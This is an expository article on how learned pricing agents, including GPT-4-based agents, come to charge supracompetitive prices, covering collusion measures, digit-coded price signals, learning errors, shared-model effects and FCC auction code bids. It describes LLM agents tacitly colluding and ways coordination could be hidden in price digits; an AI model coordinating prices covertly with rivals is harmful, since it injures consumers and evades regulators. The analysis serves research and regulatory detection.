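# Signaling conventions among learned pricing agents in repeated markets

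## Repeated pricing, learning agents and what counts as a signal

Learned pricing agents are programs that set a seller's prices and adjust them based on past sales and profits. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. When two learning agents compete repeatedly in the same market, their prices often settle above the level competition would normally produce, although nobody instructed them to aim for this. Researchers disagree about how this happens. The agents may develop shared conventions that keep prices high, or each may fail to discover that a lower price would earn it more.

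In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two firms sell competing products for 300 periods, and each leaves its pricing to its own agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agents' instructions are to seek the highest long-run profit. They do not suggest cooperating with the rival, punishing it or avoiding a price war, and they do not reveal that the rival is also a program. The agents cannot write to each other, and the only information that passes between them is their prices, which both see at the end of each period. Prices still rise well above the competitive level. If the agents coordinated to raise them, they must have done so through the prices themselves, but deciding what would count as evidence of such coordination requires some care.

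### The standard test market

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran their learning agents in it, Fish and colleagues copied it closely, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark of the field. Two firms sell one product each and choose their prices at the same moment, again and again. Customers then divide between them according to a logit formula:

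$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of customers who buy from firm $i$, and $p_i$ is its price. Each product has a score that rises with its quality $a$ and falls with its price, and its share is that score divided by the sum of all the scores. The last term in the sum is the score of buying neither product, which economists call the outside good. As both prices rise, more customers buy neither, so even a monopolist has reason to limit its prices. The parameter $\mu$ sets how different the two products seem to customers; when it is small, a slight price cut draws many customers from the other firm. The usual values are $a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$ and $\mu = 0.25$. Each unit costs the firm 1 to supply, so its profit is $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

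Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the one each firm would set in a single round given the other's price, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works it out. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale and loses some sales, and at its best price the two effects balance. That condition reduces to

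$$p = 1 + \frac{\mu}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the firm's own share of customers. With both firms at the same price, the solution is about 1.473. The monopoly price maximizes the two firms' joint profit. An owner of both firms gains nothing by taking customers from itself, so the combined share $2s$ replaces $s$ in the formula, and the solution moves up to about 1.925. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

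According to the demand formula, when both firms charge 1.473, each serves about 47% of customers and earns 0.223 per period. At 1.925 each serves only 36%, and more than a quarter of customers buy nothing, but each firm's profit is about 50% higher, at 0.337. In a single round, however, a firm gains by undercutting a rival that charges 1.925. Its best price is about 1.66, which raises its own profit for that period to 0.412 and lowers the rival's to 0.201. Either something about the repetition discourages that price cut, or the agents never find it.

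*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical results on repeated games show that firms who care enough about future profits can sustain prices anywhere from near the competitive level to near the monopoly level. Those results do not predict where in that range a particular pair of learning agents will end up.

The collusion index places an average price $\bar p$ between the two benchmarks:

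$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473}$$

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in this market. Once the pairs had settled, their prices averaged 1.775. That average is 0.302 above the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 0.452 above it, so the index is 0.302 divided by 0.452, or 0.668.

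Calvano and colleagues use a variant called the profit gain, which is calculated from profits instead of prices. With both firms at 1.775, the profit gain is about 0.87, while the price-based measure is about 0.67, because profit barely changes as prices approach the monopoly level. Studies that use different measures may therefore report different figures for much the same market.

### Two kinds of agent

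A Q-learning agent uses trial and error to learn a table of the long-run value of each price in each state. In the version that Calvano and colleagues made standard, it can charge one of 15 prices, spaced evenly from about 1.43 to 1.97, and the state is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. The table therefore covers 225 states and has 3,375 entries. The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry for the current state, though early in training it often picks a price at random instead. After each period, it updates only the entry it has just used. It starts with no knowledge of the demand formula, and it represents its rival only through the rival's last price, which is part of the state. Prices are separate labels in the table, and neighboring prices are no more related than the highest and the lowest, so the final digit of a price cannot mean anything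 to the agent, though a whole price could. The agent remembers only one period, so anything resembling a plan over several periods has to be encoded in the prices themselves. Calvano and colleagues remark that a rich set of states may make up for a short memory in this way.

A language-model agent receives its instructions and the market history as text and replies with a price. In the set-up of Fish and colleagues, each period's prompt contains the firm's goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, and a record of both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods, all rounded to two decimals. The model replies with an explanation of its reasoning, a set of "plans and insights", and a price. Because it retains nothing between calls, the researchers paste the plans and insights into the next prompt. The model itself does not change during the run, so all the learning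 takes place in the text it reads. Since prices are part of that text, the agent can respond to their individual digits. Fish and colleagues multiply all amounts of money by 3.2 or 10 in some runs, since a model might not treat 1.77 and 17.70 alike; the collusion index is the same at every scale.

Some language-model agents work from a less complete record. In their 2026 experiments, Bichler and colleagues compare the raw-history agent just described with summary agents. They label the raw-history agent P-R-1, for a price (P) chosen from raw history (R) every period (1). Summary agents read a condensed history and return a probability for each price on a grid. A program then draws prices from those probabilities until the next update, which comes every 25 periods in the version labeled D-S-25. Calling the model less often is cheaper. Using summary agents also changes what one agent can convey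 to another, because the price the rival faces is drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

Q-learning agents and language models also differ in what they have learned before they enter the market. A pair of Q-learning agents typically needs hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and any regularities in their final behavior come from that process. Two copies of the same language model have already been trained on the same vast body of text before the first period, so they may behave alike without having adapted to each other.

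### What "collusion" means

How firms arrive at a high price matters a good deal in competition law. In explicit collusion, they deal with each other directly and agree on it. In tacit collusion, each firm decides for itself, knowing that its profit depends on what the others do, and prices stay high without an agreement. Bichler and colleagues take both definitions from the OECD in their 2025 survey. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the distinction to language-model agents according to the channel they use. Collusion is explicit if they communicate on the side and tacit if they rely on public market information. On that criterion, a message hidden in the digits of a public price would count as tacit, even if it served the same purpose as a phone call.

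"Algorithmic collusion" has a broad sense and a narrow one. Fish and colleagues use the broad sense, taken from work by Abada and others, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Calvano and colleagues object to equating collusion with high prices. They require a reward-punishment scheme, a strategy that answers a rival's price cut with low prices so that cutting is unprofitable. An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak gives a good reason for this stricter standard. Its learning agents, which set quantities, restricted output most when they had no memory and no regard for the future. Punishment could not have worked under those conditions, so the agents had probably just learned badly. Bichler and colleagues in 2026 avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations. Despite its name, the collusion index measures only how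 high prices are, without identifying the cause.

### Patterns, conventions and signals

Suppose one agent's prices always end in 7, going from 1.67 to 1.77 to 1.87. So far this pattern is only a habit. A language model might pick it up from its training text and show it even in a market with no rival. Because the digit never changes, the other agent can learn nothing from it about what comes next.

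A convention is a stable pattern of behavior that suits each agent given the other's behavior, and that could have been different. Two agents that settle at a price of 1.77 have a convention if neither would gain by changing its price, given how the other would react, and if 1.81 would have worked just as well for both. A convention need not involve a signal, because a price that both agents charge in every period, whatever happens, conveys no information.

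Now suppose that the agent ends its price in 7 only when its private notes contain a plan to raise the price next period, and uses other digits the rest of the time. The rival raises its own price after a 7 and holds still otherwise. An experimenter then edits the record that the rival reads, turning 1.77 into 1.76 and leaving everything else alone, and the rival holds still. The 7 has become a signal: a feature of one agent's behavior that varies with its state or intention and changes what the other agent does because of that link. (It rests on a convention as well, since a 3 could have done the same job.)

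The example shows all three conditions for a signal. The feature must vary with the sender's state, the receiver must respond to it, and changing the feature alone must change the response. The third condition matters because both agents read the same price history. Something in that history could lead one agent to write a 7 and separately lead the other to raise its price. The two events would then be correlated in the data even though neither agent was responding to the digit.

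The test comes from research on agents that learn to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses the term positive signaling for messages that are statistically related to what the sender observes or does, and positive listening for messages that influence the receiver. The researchers trained pairs of agents on small games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which each agent could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, but changing them had almost no effect on the receiver. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the measure of influence was within 2% of the value that means no effect. The researchers then trained agents while replacing every message with a random one before delivery. The link between the sender's messages and actions was about as strong as before, at 0.198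 on their scale against 0.202. It arose because the neural network computed actions and messages from shared layers. With separate networks, the figure for the smallest games fell to 0.028.

A link between a feature and its sender's plans is weak evidence by itself because, as *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes, the receiver may be ignoring the message, however informative it is. The important evidence is whether changing the message changes what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues call this effect the causal influence of communication, and the later survey *Emergent Language* (2024) treats it as a direct measure of positive listening.

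The test is harder to run with prices. In those games a symbol had no effect on payoffs, but every price moves customers, so a rival has a reason to react to a price cut even if it takes no message from it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) quantifies this reaction for the standard market. Between the competitive and the monopoly price, a rival that only makes its best one-round reply changes its price by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit that the other firm changes its own. If a firm cuts its price from 1.77 to 1.76, such a rival should therefore move by less than half a cent. If the rival moves by ten cents, ordinary competition doesn't explain it, and the changed digit becomes a serious candidate for a signal. Large forced price cuts are much harder to interpret, because they change the rival's profits and any message at the same time.

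The altered price should also be one that the receiver encounters in ordinary play. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so blanking out a message may disrupt the receiver's behavior even when the message contained no information. A price the receiver has never encountered could have the same effect.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that testing a pair of agents only on each other cannot show whether a behavior is a strategy that each agent carries with it or a convention that exists only within the pair. They propose a rematching test, which pairs trained agents with partners they never trained with. An agent that ends every price in 7 out of habit will keep doing so with a new partner, while coordination that depends on one partner's particular reactions should break down. The result is harder to interpret with language models, because a new partner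 built on the same model may bring the same expectations to the market, so coordination that survives the swap could come from their common training.

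## What theory says about messages carried by prices

### How patient the firms must be

Two firms that compete repeatedly, with no known last period, can hold a price above the competitive one if each expects a price cut today to bring low prices later. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published a proof. In the version relevant here, sufficiently patient firms can sustain any price at which both earn more than they would by competing. Patience is measured by the discount factor, $\delta$, which is the value to the firm now of one unit of profit next period.

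*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases its model of pricing agents on the grim trigger, the simplest strategy that can sustain collusion. Each firm starts at a high price and keeps charging it as long as both firms charged it in the previous period. After any other pair of prices, it charges the competitive price. The firms then never both charge the high price again, so the punishment is permanent. Since the rule depends only on the previous period's prices, even a Q-learning agent's small table can store it.

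The profits already given for the standard test market show how patient the firms must be. To four decimals, a firm earns 0.3375 per period at the monopoly price, or 0.4117 once from its best cut and 0.2229 in every later period. Cutting doesn't pay if

$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.4117 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,0.2229,$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} = \frac{0.0742}{0.1888} \approx 0.39.$$

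This is a very low bar. A firm that reprices daily and borrows at 10% a year has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. Permanent punishment isn't necessary either. If the firms return to the monopoly price after a single period of competition, the one-time gain of 0.0742 has to be no larger than $\delta$ times the 0.1146 that the punishment costs, and the threshold rises only to 0.65. Lower prices need even less patience, because there is less to gain from undercutting them:

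| Price both firms charge | Profit of each | Best cut | Profit from the cut | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.2725 | 1.53 | 0.2778 | 0.10 |
| 1.775 | 0.3220 | 1.60 | 0.3534 | 0.24 |
| 1.925 | 0.3375 | 1.66 | 0.4117 | 0.39 |

These thresholds depend on which price cuts a firm can make. Keppo and colleagues simplify their model by letting a firm choose only between the high price and the competitive one. With the same restriction in the test market, a firm that cut its price would have to charge 1.473, which is lower than the most profitable cut and earns only 0.368, and the threshold at the monopoly price would fall from 0.39 to 0.21.

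### Choosing one price among many

A lack of patience is therefore rarely the obstacle. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.4 can sustain any whole-cent price from 1.48 to 1.92. That is 45 possible prices, not counting pairs in which the firms charge different prices, and the folk theorem doesn't determine which the firms will settle on.

Suppose that one firm plays a grim trigger strategy with a target price of 1.60 and the other plays one with a target of 1.90. In the first period the firm at 1.90 earns 0.180, less than it would by competing, while its rival earns 0.399. Each then sees a price other than its own target, treats it as a violation and drops to the competitive price for good. Either strategy could have kept prices high with a matching partner, but the firms had no common expectation about the price level.

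The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to name heads or tails, with the sole aim of matching a partner they couldn't talk to, and 36 of 42 named heads. Heads has no advantage over tails except that people say it first. Schelling called such solutions focal points. A focal price may be a round number, last year's price or a legal ceiling. Each firm tends to choose it because it expects the other to do the same.

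Which prices are focal depends on the type of agent. A price can become focal for Q-learning agents only through their own history with it. Two agents built on the same language model may both treat 1.80 as a round number and choose it independently, so they would not need a signal to coordinate on it.

A signaling convention solves a coordination problem in which the right action depends on something only one side knows. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed such conventions in *Convention* (1969), using Paul Revere's lanterns as his example. A sexton in Boston could see how the British troops were leaving the city, and Revere had to know which warning to carry. They agreed on one lantern if the troops left by land and two if by sea. The reverse would have worked equally well, but once each man expected the other to use this code, neither had a reason to depart from it. Such a convention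 needs both a rule for sending signals and a rule for responding to them.

In a pricing market, the hidden fact might be a plan to raise the price next period, as in the earlier example of the final 7. But with ten digits and ten meanings, there are 3,628,800 equally good ways to pair them, so the agents would have to settle on one before they could use it to coordinate prices. Lewis's solution also relies on a common interest, which competitors only partly share. Revere and the sexton both wanted the warning to be true, but a firm wants its rival to raise its price whether or not it means to follow, so it has a reason to send a false signal.

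### What a one-cent message costs

A firm that sends such a message loses some profit, and the demand formula gives the exact amount. If both firms charge the monopoly price and one raises its price by a cent for one period, its profit falls from 0.3375 to 0.3325, or about 1.5%. Nearly all of that loss goes to the rival, whose profit rises by 1.45%, so joint profit falls by only about 0.01%.

At the competitive price, the same message costs its sender almost nothing. Each firm is already at the top of its profit curve, where the curve is flat, so changing its price by a cent in either direction lowers its profit by about 0.04%. A one-cent increase still raises the rival's profit by 1.9%. If digit codes developed, firms would give up the least profit by starting them while the market was still competitive.

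Messages that use larger final digits cost the firm more. Raising the price by nine cents, the most that a change in the final digit can require, costs about 14% of a period's profit at the monopoly price and about 3% at the competitive price. These losses are small for a patient firm if the message leads to higher prices.

The amount of information a price can carry is not a major constraint. A final digit can distinguish at most ten messages per period, or about 3.3 bits, and two successive digits can distinguish a hundred. A message such as "I will raise my price next period" needs only one bit. Human bidders in American spectrum auctions made such a code work by using the last digits of their bids to identify the licenses they cared about.

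The harder requirement is that the receiver have a reason to read the digit. If the sender's digits are unrelated to its plans, a rival gains nothing by responding to them. If the rival never responds, the sender gains nothing by choosing its digits carefully. Neither firm can do better by changing its behavior alone, so this outcome is as stable as a working code. An accidental link between digits and plans has to start the process, such as an agent that happens to set round prices before a large move. The receiver then has to see that link often enough to learn it.

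A firm may also lie about its next price. Suppose that both firms charge 1.473 and one uses its digit to announce a move to 1.925. If the rival believes the announcement and moves there, the announcer earns 0.337 by keeping its word and 0.412 by charging 1.66 instead. Sending the message cost it about 0.0001, far too little to deter a bluff. The prospect that the rival will stop cooperating after being deceived can keep the announcer honest. If the rival would return to competing permanently, the calculation is the same as for the grim trigger, so a firm patient enough to sustain the monopoly price is also patient enough to announce it truthfully. The digit helps only with choosing the price level and date, and adds no incentive of its own.

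A patient firm could also do without it by raising its price to 1.925 and waiting. While the rival stays at 1.473, the leader's profit drops to 0.118, a loss of 0.105 per period. Once the rival follows, each earns 0.115 more than before, so the leader recovers the loss from a one-period wait in the next period. A code would save the leader that loss, which is roughly a thousand times the cost of a one-cent message. But the saving is small for agents that will meet hundreds of times, and a bare price increase has the great advantage that its meaning doesn't depend on a code.

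Using digits as messages also makes price cuts harder to punish. The grim trigger treats any departure from the target as a violation, including a one-cent message. To leave room for ten digits, the firms must tolerate a ten-cent range of prices, which a firm can abuse. If its rival charges 1.925, a firm that cuts its price by nine cents raises its profit by about 12%, roughly half of what it would gain from the best possible cut. The rival couldn't easily tell such a firm from one that had a lot of low digits to send. Agents that punish price cuts might still use a digit code, but they would have to be lenient toward small cuts and strict toward large ones.

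### When firms cannot see each other's prices

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm knows exactly what its rival charged. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats detecting secret price cuts as the central problem for any cartel. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices has to infer a cut from its own sales. In the test market, a rival's best cut from the monopoly price lowers a firm's sales by about 40%, but a bad month for the whole industry could lower them as much.

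In Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete for a fixed number of periods before they go back to restricting output. In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms have to respond to these price drops even though they know weak demand caused them, because otherwise a firm could cheat without being punished.

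Suppose that both firms in the test market see one public indicator. It always turns bad after a price cut, but it also turns bad in one period out of ten when neither firm has cut its price. Very patient firms can still sustain the monopoly price by answering each bad reading with one period of competition. They then spend one period in eleven punishing each other over false alarms. If false alarms come in three periods out of ten, one period of punishment no longer deters price cuts. Two periods do, but the firms then spend three eighths of their time in price wars set off by false alarms.

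Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed in 1986 that the best schemes of this sort can be very simple. Firms need only two regimes, the most rewarding and the harshest available, and switch between them according to the latest public evidence. Keppo and colleagues draw on this work for their prediction about unequal data. A firm that can't reliably detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them, so both firms need more patience to keep prices high.

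Hiding prices disrupts messages even more. A rival could detect a one-cent increase at the monopoly price only through a 1.45% rise in its own sales, which ordinary variation in demand would usually hide. Giving agents less information should therefore lower prices if they rely on punishment or on messages in the digits of prices. This fits one comparison of language-model agents by Bichler and colleagues, in which agents given the raw history can sustain high prices and agents given summaries drift toward the competitive level, though the summary agents differ in more than what they see. The prediction helps distinguish these explanations for high prices from two others that don't involve watching the rival's prices.

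### Learning errors that move together

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyze Q-learning agents that have no memory of past play. Each agent stores only an estimate of what each of its two actions is worth. Two agents each hold two dollars and decide whether to put them in a common pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and is split equally. If both invest, each gets $2g$. If neither does, each keeps 2. If only one invests, it gets $g$ and the other gets $2+g$. Investing corresponds to a high price and keeping the money to a low one. Whatever the other agent does, keeping the money pays $2-g$ more than investing.

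Simulated agents nevertheless cooperate much of the time when $g$ is large, in irregular cycles. While both invest, each has a good estimate of what joint investment is worth. Occasionally an agent keeps the money at random, earns $2+g$, and raises its estimate of that action. Eventually that estimate exceeds its estimate of investing, and the agent switches. Its partner, now getting only $g$ from investing, soon switches as well. Both then earn 2, and because they keep the money in nearly every period, their estimates of that action fall fast. Their estimates of investing hardly change, since they seldom try it, and still reflect the time when both were investing. Before long, investing has the higher estimate again, and the two agents return to it almost together.

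Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on both agents' actions, so their estimates err in the same direction at the same time. Neither agent is responding to a message, since neither sees the other's action, and neither is punishing the other. The pattern is also not a convention in the sense used here, because each agent would do better by keeping its money throughout.

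The mechanism depends on how often the agents experiment. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an agent picks its action at random. In a continuous-time approximation, with both agents starting from the same estimates, cooperation can survive only if

$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

At $g = 1.2$ the limit is 0.18, and at $g = 1.8$ it is 0.67. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection. Above it, the agents try the neglected action often enough to correct their mistake. The mistake also disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating what the action it didn't take would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such agents learn to avoid actions that are worse whatever the rival does. They also extend the analysis to a price-setting market, where coupling can keep prices high without a reward-punishment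 scheme.

A related error occurs when two algorithms experiment in sync. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) tests bandit algorithms, which learn from the profit of each price they try and, in most versions, keep no record of rivals' prices. Most end near the competitive price. The main exception is a pair running the same version of UCB, a rule that always picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate, without randomizing. Two identical copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on the profit from undercutting the other. Pairing UCB with a different algorithm brings prices down quickly.

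The two studies are not fully consistent, because some of the bandits that reach competitive prices experiment at random with a fixed probability, much as Banchio and Mantegazza's agents do. Coupling evidently depends on details of the algorithm as well as on the game. In Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis, the critical detail is how long the estimate for a rarely tried action stays out of date.

### One model advising both firms

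Prices can also move together when sellers use the same language model. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, suppose that two sellers follow the advice of one model, which can recommend a high or a low price. The payoffs are those of the investment game above, with $r$ in place of $g$. In each round the model is in a high-price mode with probability $\theta$, called the propensity, and the mode is the same for both sellers. Each seller's recommendation then matches the mode with probability $\rho$, called the output fidelity, independently of the other's. Fidelity is high when the developer or the user turns down the randomness in the model's output, and it falls if sellers sometimes ignore the advice.

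The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' prices and profits. If sellers who received high recommendations earned more on average than those who received low ones, $\theta$ goes up. This comparison is misleading because a seller with a high recommendation usually has a rival with a high recommendation. High prices therefore look profitable in the data, even though either seller would earn $2-r$ more if it alone switched to the low price.

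The threshold follows from a short calculation at $\theta = 1/2$, the point most favorable to high prices. The two recommendations agree with probability $k = \rho^2 + (1-\rho)^2$. A high recommendation then earns $r(1+k)$ on average, and a low one earns $2 + r(1-k)$. High prices come out ahead when $k > 1/r$, which means when fidelity exceeds

$$\rho_c = \frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}.$$

At $r = 1.5$ the critical fidelity is about 0.789. Below it, retraining always leads to low prices. Above it there are two stable outcomes, and the model's initial propensity determines which one it reaches. With fidelity $\rho = 0.85$, a model whose propensity starts below $\theta = 0.154$ ends up recommending low prices, and one that starts above it moves to $\theta = 0.846$. At $\theta = 0.846$, both sellers get a high recommendation in about 61% of rounds. Their recommendations differ in about a quarter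 of rounds, so an investigator would not find perfectly matched prices.

This threshold is the same as the limit in spontaneous coupling. An agent that experiments with probability $\varepsilon$ takes its preferred action with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, since half of its random choices are that action. Setting $\rho = 1-\varepsilon/2$ turns one formula into the other. In both models the firms' actions share a common component, and independent noise must be large enough to reveal that undercutting is profitable. The common component is a pair of synchronized estimates in spontaneous coupling and a single advisor in the other model.

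The amount of data between retrainings also matters, because small batches are noisy and can move the model out of the high-price region. Cao and Hu simulate 20 runs for each batch size at $\rho = 0.85$, starting from $\theta = 1/2$. With one round per batch, 15% of runs end at high prices. The share rises to 70% with 4 rounds, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. Since developers retrain large models only every several months, Cao and Hu argue that real batches are effectively very large.

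That conclusion rests on strong assumptions. The provider must learn what both sellers charged and earned, and must retrain the model in a way that favors whatever went with high profits. The sellers also ask for advice without supplying any market history, unlike the language-model agents in experiments. Retraining can't explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues observed, since their model stayed fixed, but a shared initial tendency toward high prices could. In their June 2026 revision, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu point out that using different providers, adding noise or following the advice less closely would all push the market toward competition.

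A shared model can also raise prices with no retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that predict something about each customer and set a high or low price accordingly. Consumers do worse as the firms' predictions become more correlated. The paper counts only coinciding errors, because two accurate predictors would often agree even if the firms had built them separately. The firms know how correlated their predictions are and account for it when choosing their best prices, so unlike the sellers in Cao and Hu's model, they aren't misreading their data.

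### High prices without threats

The folk theorem relies on threats, and both coupling and retraining on a shared model rely on mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the view, held by many economists including Calvano and colleagues, that collusion must rely on one or the other.

Two sellers compete for one buyer, who pays up to 1 and always takes the lower price, so competition would normally drive prices close to zero. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that in the long run it earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival does. If that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the learning seller wins the sale at price $p$ with probability $1-p$. It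 therefore earns $p(1-p)$ on average and learns to charge one half, which makes it 0.25 per round. Its rival wins whenever it draws a price below one half and makes 0.125 per round on average. Both earn far more than they would with prices near zero.

With a better-chosen distribution, the buyer pays more, about 0.74 on average in numerical calculations by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, and the sellers share this about equally. For a stricter class of learning algorithms, the pair of algorithms is an equilibrium in the choice of algorithm, meaning that neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by using any other program. The randomizing seller's prices don't depend on what its rival does, so it can't threaten anyone and its prices carry no signal. The learning seller raises its price because its rival's price is often high, which leaves it room to do so.

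The result requires the two sellers to play different roles. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use mean-based algorithms, a common type of no-regret algorithm that nearly always picks prices that would have done well against the rival's average past behavior.

Whether any of this counts as collusion is disputed. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that it doesn't, because collusion requires at least two participants and only the randomizing seller behaves non-competitively, by optimizing over the whole repeated game instead of over each round. The learning seller does what any good pricing algorithm would do against stable demand. Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that randomizes this way from one that just prices badly, and concludes that competitive prices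 would require rules against both. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that checks whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some price it used with another. Prices can't stay supracompetitive if both sellers pass, so at least one of them must fail, and here it is the randomizing seller.

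## Price signals and data restrictions in real markets

Human firms in several industries have already used codes like these, putting messages to their rivals into prices or the fields that accompany a price. Investigators later reconstructed some of the messages in detail. The cases show how much evidence is needed to establish that a number was a signal, and what firms did once regulators removed the number.

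### Auction bids that named a market

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licenses for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. All the licenses were on sale at once, and the auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid on any license. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the bidder. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran to six or seven figures, so a bidder could use the last three digits to give the number of any market with little effect on the price.

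Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched all 23,157 bids for messages. In one contest they reconstruct, the phone companies USWest and McLeod were bidding against each other for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. McLeod took Waterloo back but had to bid $58,000 more than before. After McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest did the same in Marshalltown, Iowa, with a bid of $62,378, and McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

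A signal has to vary with the sender's situation, and the final digits of these bids did. A bidder that picked its last three digits at random would match the contested market's number about once in a thousand bids. Cramton and Schwartz found more than 90 code bids that ended in a relevant market number. Other patterns were only habits. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a signature, whatever it was bidding on, and 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. Product prices have fewer digits that could carry a code, and a single final digit matches any given value by chance one time in ten, so a comparable case against two pricing agents would need many more observations.

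The evidence that receivers responded to the digits themselves is weaker. Cramton and Schwartz identified 37 bouts of retaliation, in which a bidder raised the price of a license its rival held in order to drive the rival out of another market. Bidders used market numbers in 23 of these bouts and won the license they wanted in 12 (52%). They used no code in the other 14 and won in 7 (50%). The comparison isn't a fair test, because Cramton and Schwartz counted a bid without a code only if its target was obvious from the context, where a number would have added little. Still, the similar success rates suggest that McLeod responded to the cost of retaking Waterloo, and that the digits only identified the market in dispute.

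Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence as circumstantial, and the effect of signaling on prices is also hard to measure. Six of the 153 bidders signaled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population. On two of the three license blocks, they paid $2.52 per resident, against $4.34 for everyone else. Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid far more than other bidders. With controls for Sprint and for differences between markets, the estimates are $3.06 for the six signalers and $4.41 for the others. On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for small firms and where competition was stiffer, the two groups' raw averages were almost equal.

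The individual licenses that bidders won by signaling were not especially cheap. Cramton and Schwartz estimate the government's direct loss at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect the indirect loss was larger, since a bidder needs to retaliate only where a rival resists, and the threat alone may have kept prices low elsewhere. That is plausible, but the six bidders may also have been better at finding bargains.

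### What replacing the digits did

In 1997 the FCC moved to fine one of the bidders, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for using the trailing digits of its bids as signals. In later auctions it also had bidders choose from a menu, usually of nine bids, instead of typing an amount. The lowest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the others were typically 10%, 20% and so on above it.

A bidder choosing among nine bids can still send about 3.2 bits of information, almost as much as a decimal digit carries, but the menu makes this expensive. The second bid is 10% higher than the first, and a bidder that wins with it has to pay the difference. On a bid of $313,000, the cheapest message would cost about $31,000, whereas USWest's three digits cost $378.

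*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares four large auctions that the FCC ran under different rules. In the last one, the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the auction was over.

| Auction | Format of bids | Bidders' names | Bids above the minimum | Bouts of apparent retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | Any amount | Public | 48.7% | Not counted |
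| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Menu | Public | 1.1% | Not counted |
| AWS-1, 2006 | Menu | Public | 1.5% | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Menu | Hidden | 0.03% | 17 |

Under the menu, bidders almost stopped bidding more than they had to, but they still retaliated. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117 T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and didn't bid for Hawaii again. It apparently understood the Columbia bid even though T-Mobile hadn't used digits to send a message.

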